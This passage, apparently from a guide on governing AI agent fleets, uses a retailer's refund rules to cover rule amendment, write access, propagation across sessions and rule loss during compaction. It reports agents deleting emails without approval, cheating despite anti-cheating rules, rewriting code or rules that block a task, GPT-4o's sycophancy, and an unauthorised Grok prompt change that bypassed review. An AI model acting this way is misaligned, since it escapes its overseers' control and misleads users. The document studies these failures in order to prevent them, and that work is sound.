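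The paper reports that none of the 30 groups that voted in the main comparison ever proposed punishment, which its appendix defines as a rule telling agents to pay to punish each other. The groups did vote for other penalties, such as 5% for contributing too little. By the appendix's count, 29 of the 30 final rulebooks had penalties that some authority was supposed to apply, but the simulation had no such authority, so these penalties were never applied. The voters may have been reluctant to punish their peers, as Niranjani and colleagues suggest, but they may also have assumed that the system would enforce the rules. The prompt for the search, the other method compared, stated the formula for the score, while the voters' published prompts did not. Agents also voted without discussion because the researchers had switched off the debate stage, although the paper calls the voting "deliberation".

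For the retailer, the results support testing an amendment in simulation before adopting it, and recording the conditions it was meant for so that someone can notice when those conditions no longer hold. The results give no strong reason to let agents ratify rules. Forty refund agents running on two vendors' models would not cast 40 independent votes, and agents that the retailer scores on speed might well vote to drop a slow check. But agents are useful for proposing amendments because they encounter the cases that a rule handles badly.

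### A procedure for the retailer

The retailer could adopt the following rule:

*R5. (a) Anyone, including an agent, may propose an amendment. Only people may approve one, and nobody may approve their own proposal.*

*(b) The finance manager approves changes to rules on payments. A second developer approves changes to rules on code.*

*(c) Changes to R1, R3, R5, the $250 cap and second check in R4, or the card-number ban need 14 days' notice and the approval of all four managers. This part prevails over part (b).*

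*(d) In an emergency, the manager on duty may lower a payment limit or suspend a permission to pay. The change ends after 72 hours unless the usual approvers confirm it.*

*(e) Within seven days of an amendment, the manager on duty may restore the previous approved text.*

*(f) Notes, memories and summaries that agents write cannot amend a rule.*

Agents need only parts (a) and (f) in their context. The other parts can go in a document for managers, where they use no tokens.

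The returns manager proposes the $100 limit with a reason and some examples of the false claims. A reviewer who did not write the proposal then looks for conflicts with other rules, corrects the recorded answers for test cases between $100 and $200, and runs agents from both vendors on those cases. The reviewer also estimates the added work. If 8% of the 1,000 daily refunds are for more than $200 and 25% are for more than $100, the five reviewing agents will have to approve 250 a day instead of 80. The finance manager weighs that against the fraud and decides. The returns manager already settles disputes about what R4 means, so if the same person could also approve amendments, nobody would be left to check either kind of decision.

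Emergency changes may restrict payments but not loosen the rules on them, because a rushed restriction is usually easier to put right than a rushed permission. Suppose customers start claiming vouchers with forged photographs on a Saturday. The manager on duty suspends vouchers, and honest customers wait until Monday. If the manager could also raise limits, anyone who staged a convincing emergency could get money out. Restrictions can still do harm, so part (d) covers only payments. A manager could not use it to stop agents from warning customers about a recalled heater. A program should remove the emergency text after 72 hours, since an agent may not know when it was added.

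Part (e) lets one person reverse an amendment quickly because the older text was already approved. After seven days, a reversal needs the full procedure, because other rules and rulings may depend on the new wording by then. The restored rule should get a new version number, because using the old number for two separate periods would make the records hard to follow. The payment system's limit has to change back too.

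Reversing a rule change affects only what agents do next. In July 2025, xAI removed a directive from its chatbot Grok after it had produced toxic posts, but people had already read the posts, as reported in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If the retailer's new limit turns out to be a mistake, someone will still have to find the customers whose refunds the agents wrongly held up. This is easier if every payment record includes the version of R4 that applied.

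### Recording an amendment

Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for building software from written specifications, has a ready-made format for amendments. Each project has a "constitution", a file of principles that the toolkit's other commands read. Someone who wants to change it submits the edit for review, justifies it with a concrete case and gets approval from someone in a role that the project specifies. Removing or redefining a principle raises the first part of the file's three-part version number, so 1.0.0 becomes 2.0.0. Adding a principle raises the second part, and clarifying the wording raises the third.

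Spec Kit also produces a Sync Impact Report, which lists the old and new version numbers, the principles that changed, the templates that need updating and any tasks left over. A report in a project by Reimes, for example, records a move from 2.0.0 to 2.1.0, names the one principle that gained a new area for AI code, and lists three templates as updated. For the refund limit, the retailer's report might read:

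*Version 12.0.0 to 13.0.0. Changed: R4, limit lowered from $200 to $100. Also affected: R12 (recalled heaters, $300), which stays in force unless repealed by name; all rulings on R4; the limit in the payment system; 11 test cases. Still to do: decide whether to repeal R12.*

This list is probably more useful than the version number, which shows whether conduct that used to comply may now break a rule, not how dangerous the change is. Lowering R4's limit raises the first part of the number, because an agent that pays $150 without approval now breaks the rule. Raising the limit to $2,000 would be more dangerous, but Spec Kit counts relaxing a constraint as a second-part change. The retailer should therefore use R5, not the version number, to decide who must approve a change. Spec Kit's final checks cover unfilled blanks, the version number, dates and wording, but not whether anyone approved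 the change, so the retailer would have to enforce approval separately.

Spec Kit edits the text in place. In *Constitutions, Not Specs*, the developer kody-w argues for leaving the old text unchanged and appending amendments, as in the US Constitution. kody-w runs a fleet of 136 agents and reasons that if someone quietly rewrites a rule, agents started before the change will follow different rules from those started after it, with no way to tell when or why they diverged. Each amendment describes the problem that prompted it, the principle, how that principle is enforced and what would break without it. One cites an incident on 28 March 2026, when a routine file update emptied the list of agents and all 136 disappeared until someone restored the list by hand.

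The reasons and dates are worth keeping, since a manager who knows why a rule exists is less likely to repeal it by mistake. But appending is a poor way to write text that agents must read on every call. kody-w's file has grown to 192 KB, six times what Codex loads from project files by default. Appending would also leave both "more than $200" and a later "$100" in R4, and an agent might act on the wrong one. To deal with the length, kody-w says that agents should read a small core of principles and look up amendments when they need them, and that settings that change often should be kept out of the constitution. kody-w gives no measurements of how well agents follow either kind of text.

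The retailer can combine the two methods by giving agents a clean current text and recording every amendment, with its reason and impact report, in a history that nobody can edit. Adjudicators and managers can consult this history. Neither method ensures that an agent already at work will see a change, because that depends on how the retailer distributes it.

### Who can write to the file

Agents treat any text in the system prompt as having the retailer's authority, so they cannot tell an amendment the finance manager approved from one an intruder typed. Anyone who can edit the rulebook can redirect all 60 agents at once, whereas deceiving one agent in a chat affects only one case. The retailer should therefore protect write access to the rulebook as carefully as access to the payment system.

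An incident with xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen without such protection. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. According to the company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said that the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock. It did not say who made the change or how they got past the review.

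It was the second such explanation in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). If xAI's accounts are accurate, the company had a rule about changing the prompt but no reliable way to stop someone from breaking it.

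The retailer can avoid this by making unapproved changes impossible to deploy. The system that stores the rulebook should reject an edit, even from an administrator, until the people named in R5 have approved that exact text. The program that builds each agent's prompt should load only approved versions and alert someone if the file differs from the approved text. Publishing the prompt, as xAI promised to do, lets outsiders spot a strange instruction. It would also show dishonest customers the exact refund limit, so the retailer may prefer to share the rulebook and its history only with staff.

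The 15 coding agents need particular attention because they routinely edit files in the repositories that hold AGENTS.md. If a rule blocks its task, an agent might rewrite the rule as part of the work, without intending to deceive anyone. Each repository should reject changes to AGENTS.md from agents' accounts. Agents can propose changes under R5(a) instead.

### Amendments that agents write for themselves

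An agent that keeps notes between sessions can change the rules it works under even when the rulebook is locked. Suppose a refund agent asks for approval of a $130 refund on a busy afternoon, and a manager replies, "Fine, don't wait for a reviewer today." The agent saves a note that small refunds do not need a reviewer when the queue is long. The next session loads this note along with R4. The manager meant only that afternoon, but the note has no end date, and nobody approved it as a rule. If the fleet shares its memory, all 40 refund agents may start to follow it.

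No one in this example has acted in bad faith, which makes the problem hard to notice. A customer could also plant a false note, as they could in an unprotected ruling log. Notes can become wrong even if no one edits them. An agent that wrote down "limit is $200" may keep using that figure after the amendment.

Under R5(f), such notes have no authority, but the rule is only text and agents may not always follow it. The retailer can reduce the risk by restricting what an agent may save. Facts about a case or a tool, such as "the carrier's website is slow on Mondays", are usually harmless. Statements about what agents may, must or need not do should go to a person as proposals. A model could sort the notes, though it would miss some. Notes should also expire, and the agent should look up limits in the rulebook instead of copying them into notes.

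The retailer can check whether an agent's notes have changed its behavior by running R4's test cases twice, once with the agent's memory on and once with it off. If the agent asks for approval only when its memory is off, someone should read the notes. If a dozen agents have independently recorded the same workaround for R4, the rule may be obstructing ordinary work, and the returns manager should consider proposing an amendment.

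## Getting a change to every agent

At 9:00 on Monday 4 May 2026, the finance manager approves version 13 of the rulebook, which lowers R4's limit from $200 to $100. A minute later, the approved file contains the new limit, but all 60 agents still have the old one in their context windows. Propagation is the process by which an amendment comes to govern what every agent does. Until propagation is complete, some agents still act on the old text, and the fleet is in a mixed-version period. During this period, whether a customer's $150 claim needs a reviewer's approval depends on which agent replies.

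After the file is published, each agent's program has to fetch the new text and put it in the model's context. The model then has to follow the new text instead of an older copy that may still be there.

### Where the old limit survives

An agent's program sends the whole context with every call, so it could in principle insert a new rulebook at the next call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code instead reads its main instruction files when a session starts and holds them in memory, so an edit has no effect until someone clears or compacts the conversation or restarts the program.

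The provider caches the start of each request, so when text early in the context is replaced, it has to reprocess everything after the change. For the retailer, each amendment makes one call per agent slower and more expensive, which is a minor drawback for a rule about payments. The retailer's own program builds the refund agents' prompts, so it can insert the current rulebook at every call.

Restarting an agent does not always give it the new rules. A resumed Claude Code session keeps the system prompt it started with until the next compaction, even if the launch command now supplies different text. Subagents have their own copies of the rules, so if a parent agent gets the new limit at 10:00, a subagent that started at 8:30 still has the old one. A fork inherits its parent's conversation and system prompt, including any outdated rules.

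| Where the old limit remains | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Main instruction file in a running Claude Code session | Clearing or compacting the conversation, or restarting |
| Subdirectory file that the session has already loaded | Compaction; the new text loads when the agent next opens a file there |
| System prompt of a resumed session | Compaction, or a new session |
| A running subagent | Replacing it with one that loads the new text |
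| Notes an agent saved for later sessions | Someone corrects or deletes them |
| Rulings, test cases, reply templates and help pages | Someone updates each one |

The impact report for the amendment lists most of the documents in the last row, but it can miss some, so the retailer should also search everything its agents read for "$200". According to Anthropic, Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command has Claude check instruction files for outdated or conflicting content and suggest edits. The command would not find an old limit on the retailer's public returns page. A better long-term solution is to state the figure only in R4 and have other documents refer to "the limit in R4".

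### How long the two limits coexist

Suppose agents read the rulebook only at session start, and each new session loads version 13. Suppose also that the time each session has left follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 hours, so a session is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already run. The chance that a session is still running after t hours is

q = e^(−t/4).

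The expected number of outdated agents is 60q. Two agents picked at random hold different versions if exactly one of them is outdated, which has probability 2q(1 − q).

| Hours after the change | Expected number of outdated agents | Chance that two agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 34% |
| 2.8 | 30 | 50% |
| 4 | 22.1 | 47% |
| 8 | 8.1 | 23% |
| 16.4 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Disagreement peaks after 2.8 hours, when half the agents are outdated. If an agent then sends a customer's $150 claim to a reviewer, the customer can start a new chat, with an even chance of reaching an agent that pays at once.

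The expected number of outdated agents falls below one after 4 × ln 60 = 16.4 hours, but there is still a 64% chance at that point that at least one agent is outdated. The retailer would have to wait about 28 hours to be 95% sure that none is. Even that could be too short, because real sessions don't all end on this schedule. Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change to centrally managed settings. The retailer can avoid this by setting a maximum session length.

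The delay would also let about 28 refunds of between $100 and $200 go out without approval if R4's text were the only control. On the figures the reviewer used for the amendment, 17% of the 1,000 daily refunds are in that range, or about seven an hour if the fleet works around the clock, and the average agent stays outdated for 4 hours.

### Four ways to deliver the new text

With polling, each agent's program checks for a new version at fixed intervals. If the programs check every 15 minutes and their checks are spread evenly, 60 × (1 − t/15) agents are outdated after t minutes, ignoring the few whose sessions end first. The chance that two agents have different versions still peaks at one half, but it does so after 7.5 minutes and falls to zero after 15, when every agent is up to date.

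Claude Code already polls for a company's centrally managed settings, at startup and then every hour, according to Anthropic. If the network fails, it normally keeps using the last copy, but an administrator can make it refuse to start without fresh settings. Most changes reach running sessions, though some take effect only at the next launch. A company can include instruction text in these settings, but the retailer should test whether a running session passes changes to that text on to the model.

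The retailer could instead push a notice to every running session. A notice can arrive within seconds, and adding it to the end of the conversation leaves the cached part intact. But a disconnected session may miss it, and the old rule remains earlier in the context. The notice should therefore arrive with the same authority as the rulebook and cancel the old wording explicitly:

*Rulebook version 13, in force from 9:00 on 4 May 2026. The limit in R4 is now $100. This replaces the $200 limit, including any copy of it in a summary or note.*

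The safest method for payments is to check the rulebook version before each one. The payment system compares the version in the agent's context with the current version. If they differ, it rejects the payment, and the agent's program loads the new text before the agent tries again. If the system can't get the current version, it should hold the payment. Checking 1,000 refunds a day takes 1,000 checks, whereas 60 agents polling every 15 minutes around the clock make 5,760.

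| Method | Average delay | Refunds paid under the old limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at session start | 4 hours | About 28 | Long sessions stay outdated |
| Hourly polling | 30 minutes | 3 or 4 | A failed fetch leaves the old text in use |
| 15-minute polling | 7.5 minutes | About 1 | As for hourly polling |
| Pushed notice | Seconds | Close to 0 | Some sessions may miss it |
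| Version check before payment | None at the moment of payment | 0, if the agent follows the new text | It does not cover what the agent has already told the customer |

An agent with the old text can promise a customer $150 before it tries to pay, and a version check comes too late to prevent that. The retailer should therefore combine the check with polling every 15 minutes.

### A minimum version for each case

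Google had a similar problem with permissions to open files. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that checks these permissions for services including Drive and YouTube. The system keeps copies of the permission data around the world. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list and then asks Charlie to put new documents in the folder. If a server still uses the old list, Bob can read the new documents. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

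Fetching the latest access list for every request would be slow. So when someone changes a document, Zanzibar issues a token that encodes a time, and the service that holds the document stores the token with it. Later permission checks include the token, and the server can use a nearby, slightly out-of-date copy of the list as long as the copy is at least as recent as that time.

The retailer can do the same with version numbers. Its case system stamps every new case with the current rulebook version, and an agent's program must load at least that version before the agent takes the case. A case that a customer opens at 9:05 is stamped 13, so an agent still on version 12 must reload first. Every handoff should also include the stamp, so an orchestrator on version 13 cannot pass work to a subagent that will apply version 12.

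A stamp sets only a minimum version, so an agent could still finish a case from 8:55 under version 12. The check at payment is therefore still necessary. A program can apply Zanzibar's access lists exactly, but a model can misapply R4 even with the current version in its context. So after the change, the retailer should check which version each kind of agent loaded and run a few $150 test cases through it.

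### Work begun under the old rule

At 8:50 an agent promised a customer $150, and at 9:10 it is ready to pay. Legislators usually deal with such cases in a transitional provision, and the amendment to R4 needs one too:

*The $100 limit applies to every payment from 9:00 on 4 May 2026, whenever the case began. If an agent promised the amount before then, a reviewer should approve it unless there are signs of fraud. Earlier approvals remain valid.*

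The new rule applies to open cases because some of them may contain the false claims that prompted the amendment. An honest customer has to wait for a reviewer but still gets the money.

Some tasks should finish under the rule they started with. If a coding agent is halfway through renaming a database's columns when the naming rule changes, switching at once would leave a mixture of names that fits neither version. The agent should finish the renaming under the old rule, and someone can schedule the conversion afterwards. But the new rule should apply immediately when an agent's next action could cause the harm the amendment is meant to prevent.

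The retailer also has to decide when to change the limit in the payment system, which affects all 60 agents at once. If it does this before the agents get the new text, some will promise $150 and then find the payment fails. If the text goes out first, updated agents will ask for approval on slightly smaller payments than the system requires, but outdated ones will keep paying false claims. With fraud under way, the retailer should change the payment system first and accept some broken promises. It should do the same when raising the limit to $250, because agents with the old text would then only ask for approvals they no longer needed.

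### What compaction does to rules

Claude Code reloads the main project file after compaction, so compaction can give the new R4 to an agent that still has the old one. Anthropic advises moving a rule to the main file if it must persist but loads only for certain folders or files.

Agents can stop following a rule that exists only in the conversation once that conversation is compacted. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule and some routine work, followed by a request that the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of cases, compared with the 47% of cases in which they did what it forbade when they had never been given a rule. For the rule most like R4, a ban on purchases over $100, the violation rate rose from 0% to 43%.

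The loss of the rule itself seems to explain the result. When Chen gave one of the models, GLM-5.1, the same summary with and without the rule, it broke the rule in 0% of cases with it and 60% without it. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the program preserved, but an increase of 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. However, Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. Lengthening them from 15 words to 300 raised the share that retained the rule from 23% to 88%.

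Longer summaries by stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the summarisation prompt told the models to keep constraints, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, because each summary drew on the one before. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first summary, so the lost rules cannot explain why they began.

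Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written. R4 is about how to work, so an agent that loses it can't recover it from a half-finished refund.

Repeating a rule after compaction helps but may not fully restore its effect. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, or in 13 when the user's next message repeated the instruction. In one of the sessions, the summary had described the task as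 deleting emails, which may be why the reminder was not always enough.

In a wider test, mostly with small or older models, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. When a separate program extracted the instructions and added them after the summary, over 90% were kept. The retailer already has the text of R4, so it can skip the extraction. Its program should add the current version after every compaction. In Chen's experiment, a similar measure used about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%.

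These experiments kept the rules the same throughout. After an amendment, a summary can do harm by preserving the old rule. One of the compaction prompts in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) has the agent list the rules that apply and any approvals it received. The summary then appears in the next context as the agent's own earlier work. A refund agent that summarized its context this way at 8:50 would record the $200 limit. At 10:00, its context could contain both the new $100 limit in the rulebook and the old $200 limit in the summary.

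Summaries should therefore cite rules by number and version without quoting them, for example "R4, version 12, applied; $80 paid so far". The program can then supply the current wording. Saved notes that have become outdated should be withdrawn. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that when facts reversed, memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory, while withdrawing contradicted entries kept answers accurate. Claude Code records when it last wrote many of its notes, so after the amendment the retailer can search for notes about refund limits last written before 4 May.

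### When the file is older than the code

The retailer's coding agents have the opposite problem when the code changes and nobody updates AGENTS.md. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since someone added them. Some of these files may still have been correct, but in another study they cite, 23% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. This also happens in well-maintained projects. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a software library, one of its instruction files for agents listed version 18 for 13 days.

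Xu and Wu measured what agents do with such a file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might use logging for messages while the file specified print. Adding the requested feature involved four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds. Each kind appeared in both directions, so a model's preference for logging or print could not explain the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice in each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

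In one condition the agents had only the project's outdated file. In the other, they also had a sentence in the user's own instruction file telling them to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Outdated file only | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, both agents | 90.1% | Not more than 8.6% |
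| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

When Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code this way. It nearly always reported the conflict but usually followed the file anyway.

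Xu and Wu attribute the agents' choices to the instruction hierarchy, since the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. The effect of the sentence fits this explanation, because the sentence makes following the code an instruction too. But they did not test the explanation directly, for example by delivering the outdated file as tool output. The projects were also small, and the file was always the outdated source.

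That last point matters for amendments because sometimes the code needs to change. Suppose the retailer's programs store prices as decimal numbers, which causes rounding errors, and an amendment requires new code to store them as whole cents. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, agents would probably follow the old code and the amendment would have little effect. Without it, the agents' tendency to follow the file over the code helps the amendment take effect. The same remedy would also be wrong for R4, since the payment records contain thousands of refunds between $100 and $200 that nobody reviewed.

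Xu and Wu point out that instruction files mix rules with descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, and an agent can check it. The retailer could build this distinction into its own version of the sentence:

*If AGENTS.md describes existing code and the code differs, follow the code and report the difference. If AGENTS.md gives a dated rule for new work, follow the rule even where older code does not.*

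Nobody has tested this wording, so the retailer should try it on some projects where the file is out of date and others where the code is.

### Changing a model instead of a file

If the $200 limit were trained into the models, the retailer would have to fine-tune them, test them for unintended changes in behaviour, and then replace them in every agent. It would also have no readable record of what changed, whereas anyone comparing versions 12 and 13 of the rulebook can see that one figure differs.

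OpenAI used both methods on the same problem in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

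OpenAI released the update after the model did well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. During a model rollback, then, some users still get the old version while others get the new one. Training a corrected model would take much longer than restoring a known one. The prompt edit was faster than the rollback, but OpenAI still considered the rollback necessary. This is only one episode, and OpenAI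 did not publish measurements of how much each change helped, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare in general.

Once values are trained in, they have the advantage that compaction cannot remove them. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of safety norms, which models often respect without being told, rose by only 6. So a general reluctance to leak customers' data will probably survive a long session better than a $100 limit.

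If a vendor updates its model, the retailer's agents may apply R4 differently even though its wording hasn't changed. Where a vendor offers fixed model versions, the retailer should keep using its current version until the new one has passed R4's test cases, and record both the model version and the rulebook version for every payment.
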